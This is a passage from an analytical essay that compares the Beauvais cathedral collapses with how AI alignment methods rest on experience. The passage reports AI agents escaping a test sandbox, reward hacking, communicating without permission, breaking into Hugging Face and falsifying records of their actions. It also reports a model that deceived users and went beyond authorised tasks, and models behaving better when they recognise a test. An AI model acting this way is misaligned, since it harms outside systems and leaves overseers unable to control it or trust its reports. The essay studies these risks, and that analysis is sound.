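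The damage also fits the model imperfectly. The modelled pier bends most near the aisle vault, but the collapse affected the upper parts. The masons set their new piers between the original ones, so at least the lower parts of the old piers had probably survived. In 2009 Como called slender piers, off-centre loads and creep the real causes, but he later became more cautious, and the chapter concludes that creep buckling was likely responsible "in part".

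He attributes the collapse to both size and proportion. A larger copy of a structure has less margin against buckling, but the piers at Beauvais lost much more of that margin by being thin and offset than by being large.

### The crossing tower of 1573

The cathedral's second great collapse is much better documented. Between 1563 and 1569, builders raised a stone tower with a timber spire over the crossing, where the choir meets the transept. Beauvais Cathedral gives their combined height as about 150 metres, while *Cathedral of Beauvais* (Zhang, 2021) gives 450 feet, or 137 metres. The tower and the four piers beneath it weighed about 10,000 tonnes, and the load at the foot of the piers was roughly three times what it is today.

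The choir and the two arms of the transept supported the crossing on three sides. There was no nave on the fourth side to hold back the western piers, and they began to lean. The experts who had approved the four piers before construction now warned of the missing support and recommended temporary props and two bays of nave. Work started too late, and the tower fell on 30 April 1573, minutes after a procession had left the church. Vernhes and colleagues give a slightly different sequence, in which one support fell that day and the other three in August.

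The surviving piers are up to 35 centimetres out of position at a height of 40 metres. Vernhes and colleagues think the foundations tilted as the load moved off-centre, which hastened the fall, but they consider the ground a secondary factor. Before the tower fell in 1573, people had watched the piers lean and identified the missing support in time to act. The builders had put a huge new load on an incomplete church, so the tower's fall is weak evidence about whether a completed design can safely be enlarged.

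### Did the builders push their rules too far?

Beauvais is often cited as the church where Gothic builders used their methods at a size too large for those methods to work. Rodríguez Elizalde, for example, describes it as a warning about architectural overreach by builders who relied on intuition and traditional ratios. We could conclude that a proportional rule failed at Beauvais only if we knew which rule the master used, that he followed it, and that it had worked in smaller churches.

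There is no record of which rule the builder used. The building offers only indirect evidence, because the collapse and repairs removed or altered much of the original choir. *Plotting Gothic* (Murray, 2014) describes how historians propose conflicting geometrical schemes even for churches that survive. According to the cathedral's history, the vault's height equals the choir's width, both 144 royal feet, in imitation of the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation. Such a scheme might explain the height, but it would not determine how thick the piers should be.

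French builders had also been changing the shape of their churches for more than a century. By Zhang's round figures, the interior grew from about 30 feet wide and 50 high at Saint-Denis to 50 wide and 150 high at Beauvais, so the height tripled while the width increased by two thirds. Because the proportions kept changing, builders could not tell from these churches whether any one set was safe at every size.

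The thin piers, the long bays and the probable raising of the vaults all suggest that changed proportions did more harm than size. Even so, the master may not have broken his rule. Lechler's fractions for walls and buttresses, written more than two centuries later, did not depend on the choir's height. If the master of Beauvais had a similar rule, he could have added 5 metres to the vaults and still followed it, and the fault would have been in the rule for leaving out height.

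## Which AI alignment methods rest on experience, and how have they held up?

Developers first train a large language model to predict human writing by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, then train it again to behave as they want. This second stage relies mainly on alignment heuristics, which developers keep because they have worked in practice, as masons kept their fractions. Developers train models on feedback, train them to reason about their rules, hide that reasoning from the automated graders that score them, and test their behaviour before release. No theory yet predicts from a model's training how it will behave in situations the training did not cover.

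### Training on feedback

To train a model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same request. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices, so that it can give any answer a score. If answers A and B score a and b, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is even. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 per cent. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers replace most of the human comparisons with the judgements of a model that follows a written list of principles.

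Experience shows that this turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses many harmful requests. But the score is only a stand-in for what people want. When the people comparing answers can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, both earn the same reward, and no theory predicts whether the model will learn to be truthful or merely convincing. People may also prefer answers that agree with them, which rewards sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's stated belief.

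Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether further training can correct such faults. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher. Five copies worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

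Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that improves from 60 to 70 per cent closes a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. The score for each fault was the geometric mean of three to five test results, which is found by multiplying the n results and taking the nth root. Results of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.32, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the others.

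The best methods reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. The improvement carried over to a test the automated researchers had never seen, and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 per cent of the gap in one comparison and 29 per cent in another.

The automated researchers found these methods by trial and error, and some of the results would have been hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues accepted only unusually original methods, the winning method produced much better results on power seeking but worse results on sycophancy. Training against a single test gave no general improvement. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way however a user words a request, can strengthen a fault the model already has.

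For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions favored the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while each automated winner was the best of about 150 attempts.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence on whether the methods carry over from one generation of models to the next. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The best method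 used only about 2,400 examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce a known fault if they can measure it, but weaker evidence about faults nobody has noticed, because the automated researchers need a score that they can try to raise. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable.

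### Reasoning about the rules

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers train a model to apply written rules in this reasoning. They give the model requests along with the relevant rules and collect examples in which it reasons correctly from those rules. They then use the examples to train it to reason the same way without being shown the rules, and train it further by scoring its answers.

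Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined the method with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material.

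However, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the experiments indicated that it took fewer covert actions when it thought so. In a separate experimental run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training. An increase like this could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour even if the model's behaviour outside tests stayed the same. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not recognise a test, and never when it does. The measured rate would be 9.8 per cent if it recognised 2 per cent of tests, and 7.9 per cent if it recognised 20.6 per cent.

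Recognition at that rate would explain a fall of about a fifth, far less than the thirtyfold fall that Apollo and OpenAI measured. But the rate comes from a different run and counts only cases where the model stated its suspicion. Deliberative alignment probably made a real difference, but nobody can yet calculate how much of that difference would remain in ordinary use.

### Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning

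Developers also read a model's written reasoning, usually with another model's help, to catch misconduct. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If the graders that set the reward could see the reasoning, training might make it look better without improving the model's conduct, so developers try to show graders only the model's actions and answers. They have no theory of why written reasoning is informative, or of how much exposure to graders would make it unreliable.

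OpenAI accidentally tested this when graders saw the reasoning during part of the training of its recent models. The company's analysis found no sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment, mostly agrees. This suggests a limited lapse is not disastrous, but it doesn't show that the precaution is unnecessary.

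Even informative reasoning only helps developers notice misconduct. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". They gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, the category that covers the most serious risks from AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools. They escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never planned to release.

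The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test tasks. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI cites the old example of a boat-racing program that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The agents in July also persisted with tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

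OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but many kept working because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the extra work could not raise their scores.

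OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it. The company also believes the unauthorised communication came from exercises that taught agents to cooperate on shared tasks. It was reasonable to teach agents to succeed and to cooperate, but OpenAI had no theory that would have let it predict how these lessons would combine.

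The alignment training did not fail completely, since some agents refused to join in and others objected to particular tactics. OpenAI had also run the evaluation without many of the safeguards it gives its customers. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce a model's rate of tampering with its surroundings more than a hundredfold in the same evaluation. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but it also means that a model's good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

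Most of the evidence about causes comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked Redwood and METR, another independent research group, to analyse the event. But it limited their analysis to 7 to 13 July, while the training that contributed to the behaviour took place in May and June.

In late May, before the break-in, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such warnings or failed to act on them. Better procedures might therefore have prevented the break-in even without a better understanding of the model.

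OpenAI has since changed its alignment training so that its graders more often assess how an agent completed a task, and they now reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The company is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. These are sensible responses to the faults in the July incident, but OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble it.

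### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, developers run it through trial situations and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a continuing cycle of measurement and experiment, in which the company adds tests as models gain new abilities and people find new uses for them.

Statistics gives part of the missing theory. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand clean trials, that limit is about 3 in 1,000, and a model failing at that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. The calculation assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use, and developers have no theory for how to draw such a sample when a model has new abilities.

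In July 2026, OpenAI reported having this problem with a model for long tasks. Employees using the model saw misconduct that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, built new tests and replayed some of the situations with stronger safeguards. The stronger safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking them first.

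The model had improved in other ways. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. If rewarding persistence also encourages an agent to exceed its permission, the developer has to find the balance by experiment, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the balance can worsen from one version to the next.

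According to the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal part of business. He is partly right, since a test that stops a bad product has done its job, but the tests caught the fault only after training had produced it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would investigate the root cause and use the same base model for later versions, with more reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

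### Arguing that a model is safe

On the day of that announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

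Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for advanced models, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines how AI developers should adapt them. Anthropic sketched some possible arguments in 2024. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

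OpenAI's proposed case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the requirements. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and keep a model's reasoning hidden from graders. They should also track how often models recognise a test, with thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

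*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the guidelines also require someone other than the case's author to look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report. The training team must reply to it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

In a safety case, developers have to explain why they expect a method to keep working, which a list of test scores does not require. But the explanation still depends on the same heuristics and tests. If nobody knows how far good behaviour in a test carries over to a more capable model, writing the argument down will make that uncertainty visible but will not resolve it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to bring up to aviation standards because new and complex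 behaviour appears at each level of capability.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without live internet access and depends heavily on containment and monitoring.

On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose this criterion because it had found that models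 become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether a developer had met such a requirement. Brundage (2026) warned in January that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge companies' safety claims. OpenAI's proposal has the same weakness because it would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's published figures for its own models come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

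## Does the Gothic case support relying on such methods?

A developer about to train a more capable model is in much the same position as a master about to build a higher vault. The methods have worked so far, and nobody can calculate whether they will work next time. An optimist could point to the cathedrals and argue:

1. Gothic masons built reliably without a theory of structures.
2. When engineers at last had a sound theory, it confirmed the masons' rules.
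3. The lack of a theory is therefore only weak evidence that a working method will fail.

The best support for this conclusion is that experts who did have theories misjudged masonry twice. Galileo's law seemed to rule out fixed proportions for large churches, and Huerta notes that historians of engineering often accepted it uncritically and dismissed the masons' geometry as unscientific. Elastic theory later led engineers to reject sound equilibrium calculations, until Heyman showed that the calculations were valid. Engineers could still easily make the same mistake. Heyman (2018) points out that those who inspect old churches today trained on steel and concrete, and are used to getting designs accepted by satisfying an official code.

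No writer on AI alignment seems to have developed this argument from Gothic churches. Hammack used the cathedrals to defend rules of thumb in engineering generally. The closest comparison is in *We Call Them AI but That Confuses and Distracts Us*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Michael I. Jordan that AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) dates to 2018. Jordan likened AI systems to the buildings and bridges people built before civil engineering existed. He meant this as a criticism, because developers were combining the parts of AI systems without principles for doing so.

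When a colleague compared machine learning to alchemy, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI’s Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, a critic named Gilbert objects that such engineers could build on natural science. The Gothic masons had no science of mechanics to build on, so they support LeCun's point better than his own examples do.

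But LeCun was defending inventions that work, and a working invention can still be dangerous. Steam engines pumped water and drove machinery for decades while their boilers kept exploding. *cli's Shortform*, a forum post, suggests that safety engineering for bridges also came well after people knew how to build them. Masonry is unusual because a vault's main job is to stay up under its own weight, so a vault that works is already safe in the most important respect. An AI model can do its job very well and still be unsafe.

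### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is only partly established, since nobody has counted the vaults that fell. *Faith-Based Architecture* (2007), a blog post, quotes a passage that refers to many structural failures in Gothic cathedrals. It says builders blamed these failures on departures from strict proportion, and some responded to signs of distress by building on until the geometry was regular. A quotation in a blog post is weak evidence for how often this happened. Building on was also not entirely unreasonable, because an unfinished church may lack the weight or opposing thrust that will later steady it. Still, a builder who blamed irregular proportions could take a real warning as a reason to continue.

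The second premise needs a qualification. Modern theory confirmed some of the rules, for light vaults over short bays with well-bonded walls, but it contradicted San Nicolás's claim that a cross vault with enough filling needs no buttresses. Before the theory existed, builders could not easily tell good traditional rules from bad ones. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) similarly argues that without a mature science of AI, officials will be unable to tell real solutions from false ones. The deputies at Milan had this trouble when Mignot and their own engineers disagreed.

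The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't give developers much. The rule for updating odds on new evidence makes this clear:

odds that a method will work next time, after learning that it has no theory = odds before × P(no theory, if it will work) / P(no theory, if it will fail).

In 1500 no structural rule had a theory behind it. The probability of lacking a theory was therefore close to 1 for good and bad rules alike, so the lack of one didn't change the odds that a rule was good. The same is true of today's alignment heuristics. Since the lack of a theory is little reason to expect failure and no reason to expect success, developers have to base their confidence on the method's record and on how closely the next model will resemble the last.

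The two scientific misjudgements also don't show that practice is generally a better guide than theory. Both made sound structures look unsound, but engineers made the opposite mistake too. For more than a century, they treated buttresses as solid blocks and overestimated the thrust the buttresses could resist. This history is a good reason to check a theory's assumptions against real structures.

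### The steam engine on Olah's scale

Writers on alignment usually make this kind of comparison with machines. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP (an unsolved problem in mathematics), to impossible. The steam engine stands for a problem that people can solve by trial and improvement. Gothic building probably belongs near the steam engine.

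It is unclear whether the scale measures the amount of work or the kind of difficulty. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* treats it as a measure of the amount of work and estimates how much went into each problem.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
| Rocketry to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
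| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam-engine safety but easier than Apollo. Its person-year estimates are rough at best, because they came from AI models that disagreed widely about how much work has been done on alignment. The estimates also can't show how much work remains. The breakdown for steam is more informative. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years, so much of the work of making steam safe was routine inspection of a danger people already understood.

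In late 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he places alignment at the steam-engine mark and expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could still be as hard as Apollo, and that developers have seen little evidence against this. He considers current models fairly well aligned, but people can still check these models' output by reading it. His colleague Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

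A method's track record on easy cases is good evidence about hard cases only if the two are alike in the ways that affect whether the method works. The masons' rules carried over to larger churches because of particular features of stone, and alignment heuristics may have no similar basis for carrying over to harder cases.

### What stays the same as models grow

In a larger copy of a church, the weight that steadies a buttress grows in proportion to the thrust, but the strength of the stone does not. Similarly, an alignment method would still work on larger models if whatever it depends on grew in proportion to the danger.

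Language models trained to predict text have so far remained predictors without goals of their own, even as they have grown much larger. Hubinger and his co-authors had argued in advance that this kind of training would produce a predictor at any size. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger saw a 5 to 10 per cent chance that simply enlarging such models would produce catastrophic misalignment. Nearly two years later, he had lowered his estimate to 1 to 5 per cent. The methods that Chen and colleagues found also carried over to somewhat larger models.

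Human oversight, however, looks more like the strength of stone, because people's ability to judge an answer stays roughly constant while models' answers become more complicated. Beyond some point, developers can't tell which answers to reward, and adding judges of the same ability won't necessarily help.

Greater capability may also change what training selects. Hubinger describes a model as able to adopt different characters. A weak model is bad at acting as a superintelligent AI would, so training favours simpler characters drawn from fiction about AI. A stronger model can play the superintelligent character well. If that character is misaligned, it may be much better at hiding this than any character developers have dealt with before.

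Hubinger sees interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as the best hope for a check that doesn't weaken with scale. A more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test, but he sees no clear reason why it would be better at keeping its deception out of its internal processing. If he is right, developers may eventually have something like the line of thrust, but they would still need to know which readings indicate danger, as an engineer knows that the line must not leave the masonry.

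### Margins and warnings

The masons could use crude rules because the range of safe dimensions was wide and the stone was rarely close to crushing.

Developers can try to build a margin by combining several protections. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and recommends layers of defence before and after release. If three layers each independently miss one dangerous act in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if whatever defeats one layer also defeats the others, all three will miss one in ten. A model that could recognise when people were watching it might get past several layers at once.

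Hubinger also wants training to give models such a firmly good character that stray influences in a complex training process can't displace it. He calls this a "buffer", and it serves the same purpose as extra thickness in an arch. But an engineer can measure an arch and calculate how thin it could safely be. A low rate of misconduct in tests doesn't show developers how much buffer a model has, just as a buttress that is still standing may be close to overturning.

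Builders could often see cracks and leaning piers before an old church collapsed, although at Beauvais in 1573 they responded too late. Current AI models also show warning signs. Hubinger observes that misaligned models have reasoned in plain view, and that researchers could bring out the misconduct with invented scenarios. According to *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer but did little to hide it from people.

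A mason who saw a repaired crack reopen knew that something was moving, but more capable models may give less warning. A model that passes a safety test may be safe, or it may be good at hiding what it does. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* expects that developers will have to decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to take the risk of releasing a superhuman system or hold it back.

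### Testing the vault itself

Decentering tested the actual vault under its actual load, since most of that load was the vault's own weight. Developers likewise test the model they intend to release, and they can make the test resemble real use. Hubinger recommends testing models on records of the work AI companies use them for, especially AI research, where a misaligned model could do serious harm. He expects models to eventually recognise even these tests, because the records come from the past and differ systematically from new work.

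Soares thinks no rehearsal can reproduce the most important case. Suppose a country that is considering Bob for dictator first makes him mock dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but his neighbours could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his conduct is weak evidence of what he will do once he commands the army. Similarly, an AI system that could really overpower humanity would have an option it never had in training.

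Soares concludes that developers will need a theory of how AI systems think, so that they can work out how behaviour in the laboratory relates to behaviour when the stakes are real. The theory would then have to work on the first high-stakes attempt, and he is pessimistic about this as well, because theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics passed an enormous number of tests, but an engineer who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. Masonry provides an example on a smaller scale, where elastic theory agreed with the Austrian arches under light loads but failed to describe how they collapsed.

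Soares adds that a better understanding of AI would probably help developers build more powerful systems before it helped them align those systems. Heyman's theory carried no such risk because hardly anyone was still building cathedrals when it appeared in 1966.

A commenter on Soares's essay responds with the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the accepted aerodynamics was wrong, gathered their own data, and solved steering only once they had a capable glider. The commenter argues that researchers learn to control a technology by working with versions that perform well, which casts doubt on waiting for a theory. This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes to solve alignment entirely in advance. But the brothers could learn from gliders because gliders and powered aeroplanes obey the same aerodynamics, and because pilots survived most bad landings.

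The closest thing to a glider in alignment research is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so they can test whether a method detects or removes it. Hubinger considers model organisms one of the best ways to prepare for harder problems. A small block model can stand in for a large arch because the two have the same shape, but researchers don't yet know what a model organism must share with a naturally misaligned model for the comparison to hold.

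### When failure stays local

When vaults fell at Beauvais in 1284, the rounded end of the choir survived and the masons rebuilt the rest. Other builders could learn from a collapse like this without suffering one. The main dispute over the steam-engine mark on Olah's scale of alignment difficulty is whether AI developers will have the same chance.

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Dickens (2026) argues that even an easy problem could be fatal. He describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam vehicle of 1769, which had no brakes because earlier steam pumps had never needed them. Cugnot is said to have crashed it into a wall. Dickens imagines developers who align a model just below the dangerous level, then scale it up. Their methods fail on the new model in ways a little tinkering would fix, but the model escapes their control first. Alternatively, a company might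 know how to align the model but skip the work to beat a competitor. Dickens guesses that even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over, misaligned AI has about a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the underlying point in 2022, when he wrote in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He accepts in the same piece that people might well solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is roughly what the masons had.

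The cost of failure changes how good a method has to be. Suppose each of ten successive projects has a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. Masons building ten vaults would lose one about every second time they attempted such a series, and would have the wreckage to learn from. If any failure is final, the chance of getting through all ten is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60,

which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

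A commenter on Dickens's post replies that the steam-engine mark was surely meant to describe a world where developers don't have to succeed on the first try. The commenter also thinks AI progress is more continuous than Dickens allows. If current approaches work, the first superintelligent system will probably be a larger version of earlier ones, and developers will have trained many of those. A new danger could appear at any step, but it doesn't follow that one is likely at each step.

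This is a good answer to Dickens's claim that disaster is likely, but disaster remains possible. The vaults of Beauvais were only a little higher than those of Amiens, but the piers were far more slender, so a modest change in one dimension can hide a large change in another. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also predicts gradual progress, with no single moment when AI becomes generally capable. It argues that a drawback of this is that there may be no clear interval in which developers have an expert AI researcher to help with safety but have not yet deployed powerful agents widely.

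AI failures may also be harder to contain. Neighbouring bays of a church share a design, but each has its own stones, mortar and foundations. Copies of a model share parameters, so a fault in one is usually in all of them, and the copies may influence one another. *Nicholas Decker In Hell* reports that over 90 per cent of the agents then using the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. But people recovered from that incident, so for now developers can still learn from serious failures.

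### Loads that respond to the test

A vault pushes on its buttresses with the same force whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The blogger Nicholas Decker believes AI will be similar enough to a vault for ordinary engineering to work. *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes his objection to AI 2040, a proposal to pause development at a high level of capability and use AI to research alignment. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers find a cause, such as metal fatigue, and introduce inspections to prevent it. They also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for anything unusual. He expects developers to fix AI faults the same way, as each one appears.

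*Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies by imagining Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than they are. They aren't worried, because punishment has always worked. But Decker has learned to obey only while they can punish him.

The story assumes that an AI system would have something like Decker's wish to escape, and the post admits that nobody knows exactly where AI lies between aeroplanes and people. Its more careful argument is that penalising a model for cheating in training is like punishing a child for stealing biscuits. The child may learn that stealing is wrong, or only learn not to get caught. Developers can't yet tell which lesson a model has learned. If they also reward success on impossible tasks, undetected cheating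 may score best.

The July incident supports this worry, since METR found 96 agents with falsified records of their actions. Aircraft inspectors don't face this problem, because aeroplanes don't alter their own flight recorders. However, some agents refused to take part, and the post cites early research suggesting that bad habits learned in this kind of training do not immediately spread to other settings. It also accepts that developers may fix the particular fault that led to the incident.

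This difference weakens the Gothic analogy more than any other, because tests, warnings and margins are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Developers can reasonably work as the masons did on faults that appear whether or not anyone is testing, as sycophancy often does, by keeping what works, watching for trouble and enlarging in modest steps. But the masons' success provides almost no support for relying on these methods against deception, because stone does not behave differently when it is inspected.
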